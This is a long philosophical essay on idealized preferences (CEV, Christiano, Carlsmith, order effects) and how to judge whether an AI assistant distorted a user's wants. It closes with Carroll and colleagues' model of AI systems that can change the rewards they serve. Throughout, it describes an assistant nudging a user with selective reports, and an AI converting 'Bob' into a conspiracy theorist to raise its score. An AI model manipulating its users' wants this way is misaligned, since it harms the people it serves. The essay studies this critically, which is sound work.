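The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have imagined another person. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks how he would write the code for a superintelligence. Fred would need years of education, during which he would give up many of his beliefs and face moral questions he can't yet formulate. Chance events could produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize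 himself in any of them. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

Yudkowsky described the gap between the actual person and the extrapolated one with three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't.

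A version of Mara who has just read good evaluations of aid programmes is close to the actual Mara, but one who has spent fifty years running clinics and studying ethics is further away, and it is much harder to predict what she would want.

### What the extrapolation changes

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each condition changes something different about the person.

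Fred needs to know more to choose box B. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, improves people's plans. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Mara might find a way to help the clinics that takes fewer of her evenings, without caring any more or less about strangers.

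The clause about the people we wish we were covers desires that information alone might not remove. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would grow stronger over the years, and that with less hatred Fred would be horrified by his former plan. He concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

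Brandt had no comparable way to deal with the official who gives in to a bribe after vividly imagining what the money could buy. Yudkowsky could ask whether the official wants to be someone who can be swayed by money. The clause is only as reliable as the person's ideals, though, and the assistant might have changed Mara's.

Yudkowsky added growing up together because he didn't want to extrapolate the person each of us would become "in a padded cell". People predictably influence each other, and he hoped that some of this influence would make them kinder. He also allowed the procedure to leave out social influences that weren't worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trashy television. If the extrapolated Mara keeps talking to the assistant for years, the benchmark includes the influence we want to judge. But if we leave the assistant out because it is a bad influence, we have already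 judged it. The least arbitrary choice may be to leave it out only because it is the influence being judged, just as a drug trial withholds the drug from the control group whether or not the drug works.

Yudkowsky also wanted people's own wishes to govern the extrapolation, so it should include only those of Fred's desires that Fred would want included. Yudkowsky would start with a Fred who knows more and thinks faster, ask him what wisdom is, make him wiser in that sense, and then ask again. The process can't start with a wise Fred, because we would need a definition of wisdom to imagine him. Each round depends on the previous Fred's answer, so a distortion in the first Fred could affect all the later ones.

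### Coherence against extrapolation

The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and it wouldn't force them to agree where they didn't. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from an AI that turned people into paperclips, while their tastes in pizza toppings never converged. The AI should then prevent the catastrophe and take no action on pizza toppings.

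Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to bring people closer together. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. He also thought the hatreds of opposing groups would cancel out, while the goodwill of someone like Gandhi, who loved everyone, would add to the goodwill of others.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation. He considers a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite or kind in everyday life, a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support, and a better one still to how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. The universe one of them designed would usually be hell for the others. Agreement therefore becomes harder as we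 imagine people with more power to realize their ideals. Armstrong would first work out a coherent volition for humanity as it is, then extrapolate it.

A commenter replied that extrapolation need not draw on people's grand ideals. The Christian would come to expect the same concrete events as the AI, and we would ask what he wanted in those situations. He wouldn't simply be told that God does not exist and reject the claim. This helps if his ideals depend on false expectations, but the utilitarian and the libertarian could expect the same events and still want different societies.

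The same tension can arise within one person. A Mara at 0.4 and a Mara at 0.5 would both help a neighbour who had fallen on the stairs, but after decades of following different ideals, one might run a clinic while the other gave strangers almost no thought. In Armstrong's order, we would reconcile Mara's present wishes before extrapolating them. Suppose she favours 0.6 on days when the charity writes to her and 0.4 when she has just finished a chapter. Averaging these to 0.5 would make her easier to extrapolate, but it would also build the charity's influence into her starting point.

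### Why "no" should count for more than "yes"

Yudkowsky expected his AI to be wrong or uncertain about much of what people would want, especially when it extrapolated far from their present selves, so he wanted it to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

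The rule makes sense because a command steers humanity into one narrow future, while a veto usually closes off only a few possibilities. Distance, spread and muddle would all weaken a command faster than they would weaken a veto. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open and wait. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

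A finding that the assistant distorted Mara's wants resembles a veto, because we can conclude that the assistant did something wrong without deciding how Mara should live. We might accept it on weaker evidence than we would need to recommend a weight of 0.6. But stopping an influence isn't always cautious, since it may protect an older distortion such as the charity's. Unlike us, Yudkowsky's future selves have seen where a change leads, so they can veto it.

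Yudkowsky soon became less attached to these rules. In the introduction to his paper, he predicted that the text would not become badly out of date until late June 2004, but according to a note beside the prediction, it took two days. He had realized that he was confusing a procedure for finding out what kind of system humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about agreement and influence, including the extra weight for "no", into that description. He worried that if the starting procedure required too much agreement, people could never replace it with a better one.

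### What Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each of them best by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice. That may be acceptable when choosing a future, since several futures could be good. It won't do for judging the assistant if two definitions put Mara's endpoint on opposite sides of 0.45. (Joe Carlsmith has developed the objection that reflection can end in different places.)

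The AI's actions would also change the future it was trying to predict. Suppose it foresees that people will regret giving up private property and stops them. They then never have the experience that would have caused the regret, and they may come to want something else. If the AI updates its prediction and acts on it, the future changes again. Yudkowsky called this an order-of-evaluation problem and wrote that he was still working on how to keep it from becoming an infinite recursion.

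Arbital describes a related problem with asking what people would think in a thousand years. An AI that acted would affect the answer, but if it did nothing, people might damage their own minds while trying to improve them. The AI therefore needs some account of which changes count as progress. Arbital names three: having more true beliefs, considering more arguments, and understanding and controlling oneself better. The list leaves out growing up together, and it relies on self-knowledge and self-control for much of what Yudkowsky had left to people's wishes about who to be. Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. If Mara's guilt and ambition conflict, either one restraining the other could look like self-control.

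The later statement also recommends more caution about using CEV at all. It proposes limited tasks for a first advanced AI, with CEV as something people might agree to try afterwards. It adds a check that would let the extrapolated volition of the AI's builders reject the result for humanity as a whole, and a fallback that would exclude anyone who wouldn't care about others if given unchecked power.

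A note Yudkowsky added in 2023 describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes. People negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out the value of heaven, so the other 99% would give up almost anything to avoid that risk. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, could not be trusted to implement CEV. Letting ideal Maras vote, which Horne considered, could fail in the same way if a few of them cared intensely about thwarting the rest.

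### A person, a room and an unlimited computer

Christiano wanted a definition precise enough for people to find exactly what was wrong with it. He begins with data about an actual person's brain and looks for the simplest model that reproduces how the person responds to what she sees and hears. He then imagines connecting this simulated person to a computer with unlimited memory and time, which she can use to study ethics, run simulations and create colleagues to work with. Eventually the process produces a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Because the simulated person decides how the number depends on what happens in the world, she can reward the AI for doing what she thinks best.

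Nobody would need to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticizes the proposal, compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous limit, which is an exact definition even though nobody could do the counting. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about the simulation's result without running it. For example, we are confident that a thoughtful person would not end her reflections by endorsing torture, and an AI as clever as we are could reach the same conclusion.

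*What is paul-boxing?* includes Christiano's later explanation that the more important idea was "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what a person would actually do in a favourable environment. Yudkowsky's procedure changes the person, by giving Fred less hatred or more wisdom, and someone has to specify those changes. Even "know more" involves value judgments, according to Arbital. Christiano instead changes the person's surroundings and lets her decide what to learn and how to improve herself. The contrast isn't complete, because Yudkowsky also described giving someone new knowledge and watching how her opinions developed over fifty years. But he meant this to illustrate what the AI should approximate, whereas Christiano uses the person's behaviour in that environment as the definition.

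Christiano claimed only that his goal was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a short post introducing the idea, he says that you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values.

One difficulty is that living in the room might change the person. Christiano noted that she would soon realize she was in a hypothetical situation, which might alter her views about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter pointed out that she would have to create her own environment from nothing, so small early choices could affect all the later ones. She might also build herself attractive companions and put off the work forever. Mara might simulate a village without a clinic to learn what strangers need, but if the simulated villagers could suffer, she would be causing the kind of harm she was trying to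 understand.

A precise description also has to settle seemingly technical questions that affect the answer, such as how long the simulation lasts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether to simulate hunger. People are often less charitable when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But they may sympathize with others partly because they have experienced hunger themselves, so there is also a reason to include it. If Mara would arrive at 0.6 without hunger and 0.42 with it, this choice determines whether the assistant distorted her wants. A precise description specifies a procedure but gives no reason to prefer it to another equally precise one.

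Commenters also doubted that an AI could work out enough about the answer to act on it. One imagined replacing the data about the person's brain with a scrambled code that only an enormous search could reverse. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still be confident that she would oppose torture, but an AI that had only the code couldn't work this out. Christiano replied that the AI could learn from people's existing knowledge of one another, or ask them. That seems a good reply about torture, but it is weaker about Mara, because nobody knows whether she would settle at 0.4 or 0.5, and we were trying to improve on asking her.

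Another commenter worried that if the simulated person decided to put her own interests first, she might tell the AI to serve the simulation rather than the original human. Half of Mara's original weighting concerns her own projects, so it would matter whether "my novel" meant the one on the real Mara's desk or one the simulated Mara had started in the room.

### How far to extrapolate Mara

These proposals become less demanding when we use them only to judge an influence. An AI that acts on humanity's volition could do enormous damage if it gets that volition wrong, whereas we only need to know whether Mara's endpoint is above or below 0.45. We also don't need her to agree with the rest of humanity. But Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict a whole population much more reliably than it could predict any individual. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people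 would agree to something. We lose the advantage he was counting on, because Mara is one person and her future could depend on whom she happens to meet.

Yudkowsky's separate advice for ordinary people fits her case better. He thought that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. The people likely to judge the assistant, such as its developers, its competitors and regulators, have the same weaknesses, and some also have money at stake.

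A short extrapolation is often enough. If Mara sees the evidence the assistant left out, readily agrees that she was misled, and returns to 0.5, we have strong evidence of distortion without imagining her in fifty years.

Extrapolating Mara's reflection further brings in more that might correct her, but it also makes the result less certain. Suppose that her likely weights range from 0.47 to 0.52 after a week with the evidence, and from 0.3 to 0.65 after ten years of reflection. The one-week range gives a clear verdict against the assistant, but the ten-year range is too wide to give one. Yet a week might be too short for her to recognize how the charity worked on her guilt, while ten years might be long enough, so the clear verdict could be wrong. If we have specific evidence of an older distortion, such as the charity's records of how it chose its photographs, it makes more sense to show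 her that evidence as well than to extrapolate her for another decade.

We can't rely much on her ready agreement if the influence has changed what she will agree to. The Victorian woman whose upbringing taught her to submit might hear every argument against submission and reject them all, and under the rule for friends her answer would be decisive. Asking an earlier self doesn't always help either. Yudkowsky observes that if Americans in 1800 could have seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Nobody could have talked them out of this in an afternoon, so their reaction would not have shown that their descendants' values were distorted. If the earlier Mara would have rejected 0.4 however patiently someone explained it, she might have been protecting her generosity or her guilt, and we can't learn which from a short extrapolation.

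## Carlsmith's objection: reflection can end in different places

A longer extrapolation might show what the earlier Mara was protecting, but we would need reason to trust the procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anything makes one procedure the right one. In *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021), he examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after idealization. The word "because" raises Enoch's problem with the watch again. If reflection itself makes things valuable for Mara, we can't choose a procedure by how reliably it detects value.

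Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot in its software. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot hadn't changed. If Mara had a slot that read 0.5, we could do the same with her, but we would hardly need to, because we could read what she wanted from the slot. But people have desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict, and the point of idealizing them is to get a definite set of values from these. We can't require the procedure to preserve Mara's values, because she has no definite set of values until it has finished.

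### The novel and the galaxy

Suppose an altruist learns that a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. He might regard it as brainwashing, or as a glimpse of a better way to live. If he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes, but he would think that even if it had brainwashed him. A fully informed person would presumably have read the novel, so giving this altruist full information could make his reflection end in egoism.

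Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that bliss as the highest good because it rewards their brains so strongly. Travel and romantic love also reward the brain, though less strongly, so it is hard to say whether these people are addicts or have discovered how good an experience can be.

Carlsmith's most extreme case is "Galaxy Joe", a future version of himself with full information, which he guesses would require something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something the present Carlsmith has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of puppies playing in the grass, but Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing it would be a dreadful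 mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien with a human past, and Carlsmith asks whether there is even an answer as to which.

These cases are awkward for a theory of value and worse for a test of influence, because we wanted to use the benchmark to distinguish insight from mind-hacking. But we can't work out where Mara's reflection would end until we decide which experiences may shape it. Excluding the assistant doesn't solve this, because novels, friends and rival assistants might affect her in the same way.

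### Persuasion that works whatever its content

One suggestion, which Carlsmith developed in discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince Mara of anything, the fact that he convinced her of a particular claim gives her little reason to believe it.

This could be tested on the assistant. Its developers could have it nudge half of a group of volunteers towards helping strangers and the other half towards their own projects, using the same praise and selective reports. If both halves moved equally far, the method would be causing the shift regardless of which aim it promoted, and Mara would have reason to distrust its effect on her. Researchers could measure these shifts, whereas they couldn't measure her reflective endpoint.

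Carlsmith finds the criterion both too broad and too narrow. People become attached to the family and town they grew up in, and would have become attached to a different family or town if they had grown up there instead. Few of us would call these attachments mind-hacking. But the novel could work only because of its content, so the criterion would let it through. Carlsmith adds that we usually distrust an all-purpose persuader because his success doesn't depend on the truth, but on the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about values for success to depend on.

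Given that last point, the criterion still works for beliefs. An assistant that could persuade Mara equally well that aid works and that it doesn't is a bad source on aid. For wants, I would treat failing the criterion as a reason to look more closely, and a method that passes could still be brainwashing.

### Choosing a procedure

We need a way to tell good reflection procedures from bad ones, since a blow to the head can also change what a person wants. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure: without consulting the person's attitudes, by the attitudes she actually has, or by the attitudes she would have after idealization.

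Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone, whatever their attitudes. It corrects mistakes about means, like Lonnie's about milk. And a person who knows everything has nothing left to learn, so she has no reason to put off deciding. But Mara couldn't work out from knowledge alone how much clinics and novels each matter.

The procedure therefore needs further instructions, such as to reflect calmly, but Carlsmith asks why calm reflection should count for more than heated reflection, and no fact about the world settles that question. Reflective equilibrium has the same gap, because it doesn't specify how much a simple principle should weigh against a strong intuition. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, but that gives no reason to prefer simplicity where there is no independent truth to find. In its most general form, the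 underdetermination is that many procedures fit the description "ideal reflection", and choosing between them requires a judgment about what matters.

We could let Mara make that judgment and use whichever procedure she favours. Yudkowsky does this in part when he extrapolates Fred towards the person Fred wishes he were. But Mara may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about how to live, trusting long arguments with an economist one week and solitude the next. Carlsmith also questions why her views about reflection should overrule her other wants. If a woman wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't, she has two conflicting desires, and we need a reason to give the second priority. Mara's favoured procedure could also be a bad one. Some people would endorse a way of reflecting that kept them as ignorant as they are now. We would want to call that a mistake, but we can't if their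 actual attitudes set the standard.

If we appeal to what these people would choose if they were better informed, our standard becomes the procedure a person would choose after idealization, and we have to say which idealization. Picking the one she would choose after undergoing it makes the test far too easy to pass. Suppose that captors brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips. He now values paperclips, can see that the brainwashing led him to value them, and may remember it as the day he learned what matters. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". The people produced by a great many incompatible procedures would approve of the procedures that produced them.

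Adding outside checks leads to a regress. Suppose we trust Mara's reflection only if ten copies of her have thought about each step for a thousand years and approved it. The copies might be wrong too, so we could ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or a second team to check the first. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The regress is a serious problem if the procedure has to define what is valuable, because any stopping point looks arbitrary. A test of influence can stop sooner, when more checks wouldn't change the result. For example, ten copies are enough if they and a hundred copies would both put Mara's endpoint above 0.45.

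Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves which of their hypothetical selves to trust. He describes a friend who was distressed to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. This may be good advice for Mara when she is deciding how to live, but it doesn't help us judge the assistant, because the assistant may have changed her before she decides.

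### The same two texts in a different order

Even a fully specified procedure for reflection can end in more than one place. In Carlsmith's everyday example, a man meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca because she loves the Stoics, and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same books later and taken less from them.

A made-up rule shows how this could change the verdict on the assistant. Mara reads two texts, one arguing for helping strangers (position 1) and one for her own projects (position 0). She leans towards strangers when her weight is above 0.5 and towards her own projects when it is below. Each text moves her weight 40% of the way to the text's position, or only 10% if she already leans against it.

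| Starting weight | Order of the texts | After the first text | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (earlier Mara) | Helping, then projects | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 (earlier Mara) | Projects, then helping | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 (influenced Mara) | Helping, then projects | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 (influenced Mara) | Projects, then helping | 0.24 | 0.32 |

If the earlier Mara reads the case for helping first, she rises to 0.7. She is then more resistant to the case for her own projects, which brings her back only to 0.63. If she reads the same two texts in the reverse order, she falls to 0.3 and recovers to 0.37. Her actual shift from 0.5 to 0.4 is therefore a distortion of 0.1 if the benchmark is 0.63, but an improvement of 0.1 if it is 0.37.

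Rereading the two cases widens the gap. If Mara keeps alternating between them, she settles near 0.78 when she begins with the case for helping and near 0.22 when she begins with the case for her projects, measured after each pair. The influenced Mara is an example of self-ratification. Both of her endpoints are below 0.45, so the assistant passes the test on either one, even though it only moved her slightly to one side before she began to read.

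Beliefs need not depend on order in this way. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, reaches the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose Mara starts with even odds that an aid programme works. One report is four times as likely to appear if the programme works, and another is twice as likely to appear if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by four and halving them, in either order, gives 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. If she gave the second report less weight merely because it clashed with her opinion, we could show her the mistake.

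It is harder to say that Mara makes a mistake when a text about her own projects moves her less because she has come to care more about strangers. A moral realist, who thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone wants, can treat both texts as evidence about the correct weight and call her uneven response a bias. Others could require the ideal Mara to weigh the texts equally, so that she averages 1 and 0 and ends at 0.5 whichever text she reads first. But if she read two texts in favour of helping and one in favour of her projects, the average would be 0.67, so we would have to decide how many texts each side should get.

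### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The 40% and 10% are made up, but psychologists have found order effects in philosophers, who reflect for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study described two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, somebody diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody pushes a person into its path or drops him there through a trapdoor. Each participant rated both actions, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

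People rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Order also affected whether they saw a moral difference between the cases. When diverting came first, 24% gave it the same rating as pushing, compared with 45% when pushing came first. For the trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%.

The researchers asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but the order effects did not detectably shrink. The effects were also not detectably smaller among philosophers, even those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when diverting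 came first and 56% when it came second. The effect looks larger in this group, but the group had only 99 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

Wording also affected the same participants' choices, which supports Velleman's point about presenting the same facts in different pictures. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the riskier option when the description of a rescue plan gave the number of people who would die, compared with 32% when it gave the number who would be saved.

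A minute and a half is far short of ideal reflection, and a philosopher's rating of one case may not last long. The order of cases would matter more if it changed the principles people come away with, since they would then apply those principles to later cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found such an effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this, with support at 59% and 62%. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the basic finding that experts are as prone to order effects as other people. There is therefore good evidence that brief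 reflection doesn't remove order effects, but only weak evidence that these effects shape the views people finally reach.

### Simulated reflection

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated reflection with simple agents that consider cases one at a time and try to fit them to a principle. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit. Two agents with the same starting point can respond differently while both follow the method. The agents often ended at different equilibria, even when they had shared intuitions and similar strategies. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because their members talk to each other.

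*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) used a different model, in which an agent can survey all the relevant sentences at once. The agent alternately revises its commitments and its theory, looking for the combination with the best score. A combination scores higher when the theory fits the commitments and is systematic, and when the agent stays close to where it began. Sometimes two revisions score equally well, and the process branches. Freivogel found that the model didn't produce a unique result but did increase agreement.

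Both models are very simple, and Freivogel's agents reasoned about seven randomly connected sentences, not about children and clinics. Still, the models show that following the rules of reflective equilibrium does not guarantee a single endpoint. Freivogel's result also suggests that reflection can have several possible endpoints and still be constrained, which matters for what we can still say about Mara.

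### Whether reflection would converge

Longer reflection with better advice might not remove these differences. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether people with access to superintelligent AI would come to agree about what makes the future good. They think widespread agreement is unlikely, though they accept that advice from such AI could correct factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, which cause much of today's disagreement.

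Part of their case is that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres, but a small difference in direction will put them far apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement may also be shallow. Almost everyone favours health and wealth because these help with almost any goal, and people may disagree much more once they have enough of both.

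Moorhouse and MacAskill also point to "free parameters", their term for questions that a view leaves open. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are happiest. The idealization procedure also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give to intuitions and how far a person may move from her original views. If there are no objective moral facts, they see little reason for people to settle all these questions the same way. If there are such facts, agreement is more likely, but people may not want to act on what they learn.

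Carlsmith makes a similar guess about individuals. In a reply to a commenter, he expects "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions" in how one person's deliberation turns out, but he stresses that this is an empirical question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's pessimism applies only partly to Mara. They assume that nearly all the value of the future depends on hitting a narrow target, so small disagreements matter a great deal. Endpoints of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 would not count as convergence by their standard, but all three are above 0.45, so they would still count against the assistant. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargains, in which people with different values each get most of what they want. A bargain could let two ideal Maras divide her evenings between them, but it couldn't settle whether the assistant had distorted her wants.

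### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that an idealized self doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it a useful guide. We can often describe a version of ourselves that we would trust more than we trust ourselves now, for example one free from urgent danger. That version could choose the next improvement better than we could. We might avoid self-ratification by "taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to such a process.

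The advantage is that the person approves each change before it happens instead of afterward. The brainwashed man would fail this test, because he would not have agreed beforehand to become someone who cared only about paperclips. But approved steps can add up to a change the person would not have approved as a whole. Suppose Mara is willing to let any one conversation lower her weight by 0.01. Ten conversations would take her from 0.5 to 0.4, and she would have consented to each. Her six months with the assistant may have changed her in this way.

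We could also require the original Mara to approve of the whole sequence of steps. This would catch the drift, but it would rule out any change whose point she can't yet see. Christiano expected the method to lose its value after a few steps, once it had dealt with the most obvious problems. He also warned that even simple steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. For Mara, a good night's sleep and a week without the charity's letters are sensible first steps. But choosing whether she should next spend a month at a clinic or a month on her novel means choosing between the two things she is trying to weigh.

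### When every endpoint agrees

Carlsmith suggests that we may be able to tolerate many endpoints of reflection if they have enough in common. His possible selves might disagree about which incomprehensible project to pursue, but he doubts that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If none of his plausible selves wants that, it would be a mistake for him, even though no single self's judgment is decisive.

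We can treat procedures as we treated Mara's disagreeing advisers, and call an influence a distortion only if it moved her further from the endpoint of every reasonable procedure, in every reasonable order. With endpoints of 0.37 and 0.63, this rule doesn't settle whether Mara's shift from 0.5 to 0.4 was a distortion, because it moved her closer to one endpoint and further from the other. If the assistant had moved her to 0.1, she would have been further from both, so its influence would count as a distortion even though we still couldn't say how much she should care about strangers.

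With these two endpoints, any shift that leaves her below 0.24 or above 0.76 counts as bad under the rule. No shift counts as an improvement, because her original 0.5 lies between the endpoints, and moving towards one means moving away from the other. An assistant could therefore push her a long way in either direction without the rule counting the shift as bad. Closer endpoints leave less room for this. With the range of 0.47 to 0.52 that we imagined she might reach after a week with the evidence, anything below 0.44 counts as bad, including her actual 0.4.

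Requiring unanimity also means that a single procedure can block a finding of distortion. The assistant's developers could avoid such a finding by adding one procedure that leads to 0.3, such as a reading list that includes the egoist novel. Someone therefore has to decide which procedures are reasonable, which brings back some of the difficulty of telling insight from mind-hacking. But it is easier to exclude blows to the head and reading lists chosen to produce a result than to find the one correct procedure.

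The set should also exclude the influenced Mara's endpoints of 0.28 and 0.32, since the assistant helped produce them. Starting only from the earlier Mara excludes them, though the charity may still have influenced her endpoints.

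## Carroll's model: an AI that can change the wants it serves

Even if everyone agreed on which procedures were reasonable, someone would still have to work out what Mara would want after following each one. An AI system might do this better than her friends could, because it could draw on the histories of millions of people and simulate more reading and discussion than she will have time for. But a system that also talks to her can change the wants it is trying to find. Micah Carroll and four colleagues built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

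Carroll's model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process specifies the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores each step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The standard model has one fixed reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has one for each cognitive state the person could be in, and the AI's actions can move the person between these states. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person would score a step, such as values, beliefs and mood. Mara at 0.5 might give a low score to an evening when the assistant talks her out of a donation, while Mara at 0.4 might give the same evening a high one. Designers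 therefore have to choose which cognitive state's scores the AI should try to raise.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he is his usual self. His usual self rates a step 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone −100 and being shown conspiracy theories 100.

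Suppose the AI's score at each step depends on the wants Bob has at that moment. Converting him loses 100 points at first, because Bob still has his usual wants, but every later step with conspiracy theories gains 100. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 points and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The AI has an influence incentive, meaning that it can score better on its objective by changing the person.

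Designers could instead score every step by the wants Bob starts with. If he starts as his usual self, three steps of being left alone score 30 and three steps of conspiracy theories score −300, so the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, being left alone scores −300 and conspiracy theories score 300. The AI will then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again over his objections. Carroll's group call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since the AI would have kept him asking for more. An assistant that served Mara's initial wants could similarly preserve whatever the charity had done to her.

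A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become. Bob's case is ambiguous because his usual self is best served by an AI that never shows him conspiracy theories, while his converted self is best served by one that always does.

Adding the two Bobs' scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to both, so the converted Bob's great enjoyment may not justify converting him. If the usual Bob knew how the AI would use his answer, he could protect himself by scoring conversion at −1,000, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores. In another of the group's examples, both selves would rather the AI left them alone, yet adding up current scores still favours influence because the changed self scores everything higher.

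### Eight ways of keeping score

The paper compares eight objectives an AI could pursue when a person's wants can change.

| Objective | What the AI tries to raise | Result for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores by his wants at each moment | Converts him | Rewards giving him wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Scores by his wants at the end | Converts him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
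| Initial reward | Scores by his wants at the start | Keeps him as he started | Locks in old wants |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores by the wants he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better wants than he would have anyway |
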